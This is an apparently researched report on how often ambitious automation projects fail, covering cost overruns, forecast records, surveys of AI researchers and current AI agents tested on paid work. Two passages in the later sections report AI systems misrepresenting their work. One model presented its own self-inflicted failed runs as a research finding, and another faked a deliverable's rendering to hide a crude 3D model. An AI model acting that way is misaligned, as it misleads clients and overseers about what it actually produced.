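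The true record is probably worse. The researchers left out terminated projects because organisations seldom keep final figures for them. They also suspect that firms willing to share their records manage projects better than firms that refuse. They took each estimate from the final business case, after planners had studied the job, whereas companies often announce a target for a new technology much earlier, when they know less.

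Larger projects overrun more often. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that nine out of ten megaprojects, which typically cost a billion dollars or more, go over budget. One example is the British National Health Service's IT system, which overran by 400 to 700 percent. That system fits two reference classes, one with an overrun rate of 40 percent and the other, megaprojects, with a rate of 90 percent.

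### What a heavy tail does to an average

Adult heights cluster closely around the average, and nobody is three times as tall as anyone else in an ordinary crowd. Cost overruns have a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but far more common than they would be if overruns were distributed like heights. Above a doubling of cost, Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that they follow a power law with an exponent, α, of 2.3. Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is:

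(*x*/2)^−(α − 1) = (*x*/2)^−1.3

Each time *x* doubles, about 41 percent of the projects above the old value are also above the new one. The formula predicts that, of the 495 projects that more than doubled their budgets, about 200 cost more than four times the estimate, 80 more than eight times and 25 more than twenty times.

Projects in this group average 2(α − 1)/(α − 2), or about 8.7, times the estimate. By this calculation, roughly a tenth of the projects account for half of the overall mean of 1.8.

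That average is sensitive to small changes in α, because the bottom of the fraction is close to zero. When the researchers repeatedly resampled their data, α averaged 2.35 with a standard deviation of 0.2. An α of 2.55 gives an average of 5.6, while an α of 2.15 gives 15.3. If α were 2 or less, there would be no finite average, and the sample average would tend to keep rising as researchers added projects.

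When Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted only the most extreme overruns, starting at between about 7 and 19 times the estimate, the exponent fell below 2. They conclude that IT projects have no well-defined average cost overrun. That is too strong, because real budgets are finite, and it relies on roughly a hundred projects. But small samples can mislead. The worst overrun was on a minor software job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000. It adds 0.06 to the mean overrun across all 4,677 projects, but would add 2.8 to the mean of a hundred. Someone who studies a few dozen automation projects will probably either miss the worst outcomes or find one that dominates the average.

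The researchers suggest that dependencies between components cause the heavy tail. They simulated systems of 300 components, each planned to cost one unit. One component overruns by a random amount, and every component connected to it, directly or indirectly, overruns by the same amount. A 30-unit overrun in an isolated component raises the project's cost by 10 percent. If 75 other components depend on that one, the total cost is more than eight times the plan.

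The simulation produced a power law with an exponent of 2.5, similar to that in the real data, but its tail began at about 29 times the planned cost rather than twice. It also assumed that each affected component overruns by the full amount, which makes huge totals likely. The simulation shows how linked components could produce extreme overruns, but not that they did so in the real projects.

### How late ordinary projects run

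Dates matter more than budgets for forecasting deployment. Flyvbjerg and colleagues had schedules for 962 projects. Among those more than 8 percent late, they found that delays had a thinner tail than cost overruns, with an exponent of 3.3. The fitted curve implies that about a quarter of these late projects took more than twice as long as planned, and 3 percent took more than five times as long. Tesla's Model 3 production target, with a slip factor of 2.2, would be in the worst fifth of these late projects. As with costs, the data leave out cancelled projects, which may make the tail look thinner than it is.

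Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, studied 1,355 public-sector IT projects with an average initial budget of $130 million and an average duration of 35 months. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24 percent longer than planned, a slip factor of 1.24. But 18 percent of projects went more than 25 percent over budget. In that group, the median cost overrun was 130 percent and the median delay was 41 percent. Even these projects therefore tended to have smaller slip factors than Tesla's production target or Denver's airport.

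The same researchers led both studies, and both use American federal records, so the second is not fully independent confirmation of the first. Their findings on long projects also differ. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each extra year added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, but the later, larger study found no significant difference in overruns between short, medium and long projects.

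Slip factors of around two also occur outside the famous cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite Little's study of 106 software projects at a single company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst took almost seven times as long.

A forecaster also has to decide where an ambitious programme belongs in such a distribution. Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that projects whose staff described them as unique were three times as likely to go far over budget. The sponsors of a new kind of factory or a driverless car nearly always think of it as unique, so a forecast based on the median IT project is probably too optimistic.

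A project may also finish below its original budget because its sponsors have dropped most of what they wanted it to do. Over the previous four years, half of the public-sector projects had their budgets cut, by an average of 75 percent.

The 40 percent of IT projects that overran can't be used to estimate how often automation fails to reach deployment, because an overrun doesn't show whether anyone used the finished system. People may still use a payroll system that cost three times its budget to pay thousands of employees every month for twenty years. Japan's Fifth Generation project, on the other hand, built its prototype roughly to plan, but almost nobody bought the hardware.

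### Flexible factories

The best figures on factory automation in the 1980s mostly describe how well companies used it. A flexible manufacturing system is a group of computer-controlled machine tools, linked by automatic transport, that can switch between different parts. Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School compared these systems in the United States and Japan. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* reports these results:

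| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts made by the average system | 10 | 93 |
| New products a year at a typical company with a system | 1 | 22 |
| Share of capacity used | 52 percent | 84 percent |

Japanese companies used 1.6 times as much of their systems' capacity as American companies did, and made far better use of the systems' flexibility. One American manufacturer of heavy equipment made only eight different parts a year with its system, and its managers discouraged workers from changing anything. The system still raised productivity, but the company used so little of the flexibility it had paid for that calling the project simply a success or a failure would be misleading.

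*An Empirical Study of Manufacturing Flexibility in Printed-Circuit Board Assembly* (Suarez, Cusumano and Fine, 1992) examined 31 plants in Europe, Japan and the United States and found that the more automated ones tended to be less flexible. Plants were more flexible if they involved workers in solving problems, had close relationships with suppliers, and used variable wage schemes. Automation may not have caused the inflexibility, since a plant that makes only a few products has more reason to automate.

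Simpler machines spread rapidly in the same period, including numerically controlled machine tools, which cut metal by following coded instructions. In *Flexible Automation in the U.S. Engineering Industries*, Taymaz (1991) used a 1983 survey of 12,306 American plants to compare machine tools installed in the previous five years with older ones. The study found that all 43 industries it covered had moved towards flexible automation. The shares of numerically controlled lathes and machining centres among machine tools each rose by more than 700 percent.

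Taymaz adds that the technology had not handled changes in production volume as well as expected, especially in large, complex systems, while stand-alone machines could handle changes in both volume and variety. This is consistent with the integration problems at Tesla and Denver.

In a 1987 survey of 253 facilities, *An International Comparison of Flexible Manufacturing Systems Technology* found that the use of these systems was growing exponentially everywhere except Eastern Europe and predicted that the factory of the future would soon be widespread. But the survey covered facilities using the technology, so it could not show how many others had bought a system and scrapped it.

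### Failure percentages without a clear source

Some widely repeated failure rates rest on weak evidence. The best-known rates for software come from the Chaos reports of the Standish Group, a research firm. Budzier and Flyvbjerg write that the firm's figures showed virtually no success among projects costing more than $6 million, but that later academic work debunked this picture of a crisis. Other researchers criticised the firm's opaque data collection.

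Standish counted a project as successful if it met its original estimates of time and cost and delivered everything planned. An organisation could therefore improve its success rate by making more generous estimates, without getting any better at building software.

People also quote failure rates for factory automation, but the origin of these figures is unclear. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Integrated Manufacturing* called computer-integrated manufacturing, which links design, planning and production through shared computer systems, "largely unproven" and noted that few well-documented case studies existed. That is too little evidence for a precise failure rate. Forecasters should not use any of these figures as a base rate unless they can identify which projects it covers and how failure was defined.

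### How the written record distorts the rate

Even accurate case studies can give a false failure rate if some cases are more likely than others to be recorded, a distortion called a selection effect. Suppose that 30 out of 100 automation projects fail, and that journalists write up 80 percent of the failures, because malfunctioning robots make a good story, but only 20 percent of the successes. They would publish 24 accounts of failures and 14 of successes. Someone who read all 38 would find a failure rate of 63 percent, more than twice the true rate.

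Company magazines and equipment makers have the opposite incentive. The table shows how the same 100 projects would look under different habits of publication:

| Failures written up | Successes written up | Accounts of failures | Accounts of successes | Apparent failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 20 percent | 24 | 14 | 63 percent |
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 15 | 35 | 30 percent |
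| 20 percent | 80 percent | 6 | 56 | 10 percent |

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* searched publications for expert systems in operation and found 440. In October 1992, the Journal of Systems and Software published a special issue on "expert systems that failed". Because both sources selected systems by outcome, a failure rate calculated from the survey would be close to zero, and one calculated from the special issue would be close to 100 percent.

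A forecaster who knew the size of the bias could correct for it. The recorded odds of failure equal the true odds multiplied by how many times more likely failures are than successes to be published. In the first row of the table, the recorded odds are 24 to 14, or about 1.71, and failures are four times as likely to be published. Dividing 1.71 by four gives true odds of about 0.43, which corresponds to the true failure rate of 30 percent.

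Nobody knows how likely successes are to appear in articles relative to failures. If successes were four times as likely to appear as failures, the record of 24 failures and 14 successes would imply a true failure rate of 87 percent. Collecting more articles of the same kind would not reveal the true rate, because they would have the same bias.

Selection also makes the average delay look longer than it is, because a long delay makes a better story than a short one. Suppose that 75 late projects take 1.5 times as long as planned and another 25 take three times as long. Their average slip factor is about 1.9. If writers cover 20 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second, the published cases have an average slip factor of about 2.4. The slip factors of Tesla and Denver are probably biased in this way.

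### Which successes belong in the class

A reference class for estimating how often ambitious automation programmes overreach has to include those that met their goals as well as those that missed them. The safest method is to start from a list that existed before anyone knew the outcomes. Examples are the cost estimates that American agencies had to file in advance for their IT projects; Gill's catalogue, which was complete five years before the follow-up ended; and California's register of companies running driverless passenger services.

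A reference class for forecasting whether a technology will ever spread must also include slow successes, such as AT&T's automatic switching, and unglamorous ones, such as numerically controlled machine tools and welding robots. It should include successful expert systems, such as Digital's XCON and the lung-test program PUFF, as well as those that companies abandoned. Leaving out the successes would make permanent failure look more common than it was.

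Adding every successful machine would cause the opposite error. Suppose half of 100 ambitious projects fail, and a forecaster adds 900 routine equipment purchases, of which 5 percent fail. The combined failure rate is 9.5 percent, a poor estimate of the next ambitious project's risk. Buying a factory's tenth numerically controlled lathe is far less ambitious than GM's plan for driverless carts. The forecaster must therefore judge ambition by what sponsors set out to do, such as how many untried machines they planned to link or how much of a job they meant to automate. Judging it by the outcome would bring back the selection effect, because a project that went smoothly is easily mistaken for one that was never ambitious.

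## How past forecasts of automation turned out

A project can fail even when the forecast behind it is right. Argo AI shut down in 2022, but a forecast of driverless taxis in ten American cities by the end of 2026 would have been correct, because Waymo provided them. Forecasts about a technology therefore need a record separate from that of projects. The table lists some well-known forecasts, which are not a representative sample.

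| Forecast | Wording or figure | Due | Outcome | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Léon Dostert on machine translation, 1954 | Translation in important fields and several languages, "five, perhaps three years hence" | 1959 | The European Commission had several language pairs in service by about 1981 | About 5.4 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1957 | "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | About 4 |
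| Herbert Simon, 1965 | Machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" | 1985 | Unfulfilled in December 2026 | Above 3 |
| ALPAC, a US government committee, 1966 | "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" | No date | The US Air Force was using a new system by 1970 | None |
| Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt, 1983 | 50,000 to 100,000 robots in the United States | 1990 | About 40,000 in 1990, and 50,000 by the mid-1990s | About 1.6 for the lower figure |

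### Simon's twenty years

Simon, one of the founders of AI research, published the 1965 forecast in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. It gives a date for what machines would be able to do, not for what employers would use them to do. Simon expected businesses to keep employing people wherever the machines' advantage was smallest, so he did not predict mass unemployment.

Other researchers of the period were more cautious. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, from the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, describes an early survey by the British researcher Donald Michie. The median answer was fifty years, though this is rough because respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty. Fifty years from the early 1970s ended only recently, so the slip factor is just under 1.1 so far, compared with more than 3 for Simon.

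### Machine translation before and after ALPAC

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer program that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, made his forecast at the time.

Twelve years later, ALPAC reviewed the results of the government's spending on machine translation. The Air Force already had a machine translating Russian, but people had to correct so much of the output that ordinary human translation was cheaper. The committee also found no shortage of translators. It recommended research on language and on tools to help translators, and American funding for machine translation largely stopped for more than a decade.

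ALPAC was right about the systems it examined but too pessimistic about future ones. The Air Force adopted a better system, Systran, in 1970. From 1977 a Canadian program translated weather bulletins from English into French, which worked well because forecasters use few words and repeat the same phrases. Google launched its free translation service in 2006 and said ten years later that it was translating more than 100 billion words a day.

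ALPAC's forecast had no date, so nobody can calculate a slip factor for it. The forecast may also have delayed the technology by discouraging funders. That could explain part of the long delay after Dostert's forecast, so the two errors can't be assumed to be independent.

### Counting robots

Hunt and Hunt, at the Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Michigan, thought other people's forecasts of robot numbers were exaggerated, but their own forecast was still too high. They expected carmakers to have 15,000 to 25,000 robots by 1990. General Motors alone was then planning for 14,000.

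The forecast error looks smaller as an annual growth rate. The United States had about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982. Reaching the forecast range of 50,000 to 100,000 in eight years required growth of 28 to 39 percent a year, and the actual rate was about 24 percent. Overestimating annual growth by about four percentage points made the low end of the forecast a quarter too high, while overestimating it by about 15 points made the high end two and a half times the actual number.

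Robert Ayres and Steven Miller of Carnegie Mellon University estimated that robots with simple senses could in principle do several million factory jobs, but they expected the change to take decades. If each of the 40,000 robots in use in 1990 did the work of two or three people, they replaced around 100,000 workers in total. Reading the estimate of technical potential as a forecast for 1990 would therefore have overstated the number of workers replaced by a factor of more than ten.

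### Public predictions of human-level AI

The best-known study of AI predictions is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. The dates were often fifty years apart. The most common prediction was that it would arrive in 16 to 25 years, which accounted for about a third of the predictions they attributed to experts. They found no sign that people tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives.

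Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they mistook a spreadsheet column recording how each person reached a prediction for one recording whether the person was an expert. Some people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

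Predictions do differ between groups. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives these median dates for predictions made since 2000:

- **2033** for researchers working specifically on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broad human-level abilities
- **2051** for other AI researchers
- **2101** for people who were neither researchers nor futurists, although there were only six of them

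None of these median dates has passed, so they can't show which group predicts best. The difference may mean that specialists know more, or that people who think human-level AI is near are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts also suspects that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the database with 65 predictions, the dates in public statements were roughly a decade earlier than those similar people gave in surveys. The six predictions made before 1980 had especially early dates, so Simon's boldness was typical of public predictions at the time, though not of what people told Michie.

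### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid some of this bias because the organisers choose whom to ask. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. In a repeat survey in 2022, the date was 2060. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast of 2,778 researchers was 2047.

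The wording of the question affects forecasts even more than the year of the survey. In 2023, respondents put a 50 percent chance of machines being able to do every task 17 years away when they had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give the chance for particular years. Respondents gave 2116 when asked about every occupation rather than every task. A forecaster who quotes 2047 as the experts' view is quoting an average of answers that differ by decades.

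The surveys also cover narrower milestones, and some of these have now come due. This table compares the 2016 medians with what happened:

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Reached | Slip factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics competition | 33.8 years | November 2025 | 0.28 |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 8.2 years | By February 2023 | At most 0.82 |
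| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 years | By February 2023 | At most 0.86 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop's staff | 5.6 years | Not yet; robots are still slow | Above 1.8 |
| Beat the best people at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 3 years | Not by February 2023 | Above 2.2 |

The Putnam date is when the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The February 2023 judgements come from Levermore (2023), who graded all 32 milestones.

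The largest surprise in the table was in mathematics, where AI matched the best Putnam entrants about 24 years earlier than the 2016 median forecast. Armstrong and Sotala had warned that dates are hard to predict when progress needs new insights, and gave famous open problems in mathematics as an example.

By Levermore's count, 10 of the 32 milestones had been reached by February 2023, though the count could reasonably have been anywhere from 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about nine. Progress was faster than expected in text and programming and slower in games and robotics.

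Levermore also calculated the researchers' Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and the researchers scored 0.21. Multiplying all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29, so correcting for general optimism or pessimism would not have helped. But giving every milestone a 31 percent chance, the share that came true, would also have scored about 0.21. The researchers judged the overall pace well but were much worse at judging which milestones would come first.

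In the journal version of the 2023 survey, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and find that researchers' expected dates had moved later for 15 of them. This is weak evidence of slow progress, because the organisers kept asking about tasks that AI may already have mastered. For example, respondents in 2023 still gave a future date for writing simple Python code, which Levermore had already marked as done.

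### Scoring forecasts that have not come true

Simon's 1965 forecast has not yet come true, so only a minimum slip factor can be calculated, and it rises every year. Statisticians call such an observation censored. They face the same problem in medical trials when some patients are still alive at the end, and their methods for those trials also work for forecasts.

Suppose five forecasts have slip factors of 1.2, 1.5, more than 2, 3, and more than 4, where "more than" marks a forecast that is still open because it has not yet come true. A forecaster wants to know how often the slip factor exceeds 3. Dropping the two open forecasts gives zero out of three. Treating them as infinite delays gives two out of five, or 40 percent, even though the first of them might come true tomorrow with a slip factor just over 2.

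The Kaplan–Meier method counts each open forecast only for as long as anyone has observed it:

1. Four of the five forecasts lasted beyond 1.2, and three of those four lasted beyond 1.5. That leaves 60 percent.
2. The forecast that is still open at 2 leaves the count there, as neither a success nor a failure.
3. Of the two remaining forecasts, one came true at 3. Half of 60 percent is 30 percent, the estimated share that slip further.

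This assumes that a forecast still open at 2 has the same prospects as others that reached that point. The assumption fails if everyone has stopped working on the technology. Angry Birds may be a mild example of this, since a leading laboratory has little reason to spend a year on it.

Forecasts that are not yet due are also censored, and leaving them out can bias the record in the opposite direction. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to match surgeons by 2053. That forecast is still open, and its slip factor so far is more than 0.28, the value at which the Putnam forecast came true. A long-range forecast from 2016 can have come true by now only if the event came early, so scoring only the fulfilled forecasts would make the researchers look far too cautious.

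The record of forecasts of human-level AI is biased in the opposite direction. Machines can't yet do everything people can, so every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and none can yet be counted as too late. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 failed predictions in their database, all of which were necessarily too optimistic. These failures show that some people were too optimistic, but not that people generally are.

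### Capability and deployment

The surveys of researchers were about capability. Respondents had to judge whether one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task within a year, and the questions about human-level AI included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". Since 2016, their forecasts have proved too early for some kinds of task and too late for others.

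Recent forecasts of AI test scores have mostly been about right or too low. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on a very hard mathematics test was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their forecasts were about seven points too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test.

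Forecasts of deployment have more often been too early than too late. Robots spread more slowly than Hunt and Hunt expected, and driverless cars more slowly than their makers promised. Geoffrey Hinton was partly right about how well AI would read scans but wrong about the demand for radiologists. These examples all involve either machines that someone had to build and install or a legally protected profession.

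Software sold over the internet has instead exceeded forecasts. Participants in Epoch AI's study expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion. Participants also expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

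Revenue is an imperfect measure of deployment, because a customer may pay for AI even if a person still has to check everything it does. Revenue does show that companies can adopt AI faster than enthusiasts expect when they need no new machines, but it doesn't show how many jobs they have automated.

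## Whether the old causes of failure bind current AI

Researchers have tested whether the obstacles that held back robotic factories and expert systems still apply by giving current models jobs that people were paid to do.

### Tests on real jobs

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human evaluators compare this with the freelancer's version and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

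In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent, or six of 240 projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the November 2026 score as 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, which is roughly twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Part of the rise comes from a better test setup. By mid-2026 the testers were giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its drafts. An employer could provide the same setup, so this part of the gain is useful in practice too.

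The projects that took professionals longest were not the hardest for AI. Models could finish some digital art or code in minutes when a person would need hours, but they failed at jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music. Forecasters often measure AI progress in programming by the length of the tasks it can complete. The Center for AI Safety found that this method fits freelance work poorly, so a trend in programming may be of little use for predicting when AI will be able to do an architect's job.

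*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an attempt by the research group Epoch AI to automate its own work, including graphic design and planning research. Epoch graded models against the standard it expects of its employees. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment GPT-6 Astra set an output limit so low that 22 percent of its runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

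Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none met the employee standard on any task, although Fable 5.2's average had reached 82 percent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. But the result partly reflects how Epoch chooses its tasks, because a test that drops each task AI masters will include only tasks AI still fails. Epoch had already removed a charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

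Programming has changed the most. Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing to go public that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. This is deployment at scale, but it is also close to the best possible case, since Anthropic makes the model, its engineers know it well, and programmers can test code before using it.

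### Integration

Denver's airport had to fit miles of track into its buildings before its baggage system could move any bags, whereas an AI agent can often use the software a company already has. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and testing websites through the same screens a person would use. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of such computer use, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and about 75 minutes for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

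Errors can still build up over a series of tasks, but an agent that notices a mistake can often undo it and try again, which Denver's baggage carts could not do.

Deciding what an AI agent may access is now often a bigger problem than connecting the machines. An agent that can update a customer's account can also damage it, and some companies are holding back for that reason. In *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026), Rob Hornby of the consulting firm AlixPartners describes banks that worry about hacking, or about having to pay when an agent buys something the customer didn't want. He says firms that think they might be liable are "just stopping the activity".

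### Tacit knowledge

Because current models learn from examples, the slow interviews that held back expert systems no longer limit them in the same way.

Learning what a particular employer wants is harder. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphics and asked for a new one in the same style. The model crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did worse when they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement than when the task was clearly defined.

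Current AI still lacks information that nobody recorded, as Ford's quality tools did. The Remote Labor Index largely avoids this problem because each project comes with a written brief and the necessary files. But an office worker may also need to know that a client hates phone calls, or that last year's figures contain an error everyone in the department knows about. A company can give a model its emails and meeting records, which is much less work than writing thousands of rules, but these only help if someone mentioned such things in them.

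### Hardware

Robot hardware still limits the automation of physical work, though not of office work. The software that controls robots keeps improving quickly. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo Sim, a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1.

### Reliability

A success rate of 41.3 percent is far too low for unattended work, but it may be high enough for a client to try AI first. Suppose a professional charges *h* for a project, an AI attempt costs *a*, and checking the result costs *c*. A client who tries AI first, and hires the professional whenever it fails, saves money on average if the AI's success rate *p* satisfies:

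*p* > (*a* + *c*) / *h*

Suppose a professional charges $600 for a project, an AI attempt costs $150 and checking the result costs $50. The $150 is what the testers allowed Fable 5 for each project, and the other prices are invented. The AI then has to succeed more than a third of the time for trying it first to save money. Trying AI first would have cost an average of $705 per project at the mid-2026 success rate of 15.8 percent, but costs $552 at November's rate of 41.3 percent. The example shows how use could stay low for years and then rise quickly, once a steadily improving model becomes good enough to save money.

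The calculation assumes that the client can recognise bad work, which may take as much skill as doing the work. For one architecture project, the older model GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. It had faked the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A client who didn't open the 3D file would have missed this.

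AI can't yet do this checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models matched those of human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25 percent. So about two-thirds of the projects it passed, or more, were unacceptable. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track progress, but a company could not rely on it to approve finished work.

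Waymo could take the driver out of its cars partly because the cars stop and request help when they are in difficulty. An office agent that can't tell good work from bad can't tell when it needs help, which is a serious obstacle to removing people altogether. The models in Epoch's November test even preferred their own output to better work by people.

### Remaining tasks

The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick thinks the newest models almost match most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he points out that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs, and the others may involve physical work or dealing with people.

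Using a 2026 survey of American workers, the human resources association SHRM estimates that 5.1 percent of employment is in jobs that are already at least half automated and have no nontechnical barrier to replacing the worker, such as a legal requirement or customers who insist on a person. This is a measure of risk, not a forecast of job losses, because up to half of the work in these jobs is not automated. Workers may also misjudge how much of their job is automated.

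Even in programming, writing code is only part of the work. Brian Elliott, a workplace consultant whom Peck interviewed, says AI has sped up coding but not decisions about what to do with the code. In the weak-link model, those decisions limit the gain from faster coding. The AI models' poor results on Epoch's research tasks suggest that they still find it much harder to choose a worthwhile project than to carry out a well-defined one.

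### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Some employers acted as if AI could already do whole jobs, then changed their minds. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, relied heavily on chatbots for customer service. In 2025 it began recruiting people again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had gone too far. Klarna cut back its plan without returning to its old way of working. Fortune's Joshua Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*, reports that it hired only a "small number" of skilled staff directly and wanted people for complex and sensitive cases.

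The reversal at Commonwealth Bank of Australia was more complete but much smaller. The bank had decided to replace 45 customer service jobs with AI. It withdrew the cuts in 2025 and called them an "error", according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026).

Customer service seems well suited to automation because many callers ask the same simple questions. Once a chatbot handles those, the remaining calls are harder on average, and a company that based its staffing on the easy ones will have too few people. Most companies have been more cautious. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites an October 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which only 20 percent of 321 customer service leaders had reduced staff while adopting AI.

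### How many workers AI replaced and employers asked back

SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, published a much larger claim in October 2026. It reported that 19 percent of its American respondents and 13 percent of its British respondents had lost their jobs to AI and then been asked back by the same employer. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), a research firm surveyed 2,036 employed adults online in June and July, 1,029 in the United States and 1,007 in Britain.

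The American figure can't be right as a share of the workforce. Roughly 160 million people work in the United States, and 19 percent of them is about 30 million. Employers announced 54,836 job cuts that they attributed to AI in 2025 and another 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Those announcements leave out many small and unpublicised cuts, but they would have to leave out more than 99 percent of the total for SHL's figure to be right.

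Another survey suggests a much smaller number. In February 2026, Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed American adults and asked those who had been through a layoff to explain the reason in their own words. 4 Corner Resources, a staffing firm, reports that only 1 percent gave AI or automation as the main reason. This figure could be too low because some workers may not know that AI played a part, but far more of them blamed restructuring or budget cuts.

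The question's wording may explain some of SHL's result. SmarterArticles describes the group as people "laid off or replaced by AI" and later asked back. If the question used similar words, someone laid off while a factory closed for a month could truthfully have answered yes. Respondents who don't read an online survey carefully can also inflate the figure for a rare experience. The reported margin of error of five percentage points doesn't account for either problem.

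The claim also changed as it spread. Fortune reported in its headline that nearly 20 percent of American workers replaced by AI were being asked back, but the article gives 19.1 percent as a share of all American respondents. SHL asked only about invitations to return, so neither version shows how many people went back.

SHL also had a commercial reason to publicise the result. In its press release, SHL blamed companies for automating jobs before assessing the people in them, and it sells such assessments. The survey is still some evidence that companies have asked workers to come back, but it can't show how often.

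### Surveys of employers

The recruitment company Robert Half surveyed employers instead. Joshua Hong reports that among American hiring managers whose organisations had eliminated jobs because of AI, 32 percent later had to reinstate the same or similar ones. This is more plausible than SHL's figure because it covers only organisations that made such cuts. But an organisation that cut 100 jobs and restored one counts the same as one that restored them all, so the share of jobs restored could be much lower than 32 percent. Some recent cuts may still be reversed, which would raise the figure.

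Four in ten of the managers who reinstated jobs said the work needed institutional knowledge or context that AI couldn't replace, and 38 percent said they had underestimated the need for human oversight. These answers match the problems of unrecorded knowledge and reliability. But 39 percent cited growing demand, which can lead a company to rehire even when its AI works well. The survey also comes from a recruitment company, which benefits if employers believe they need to hire.

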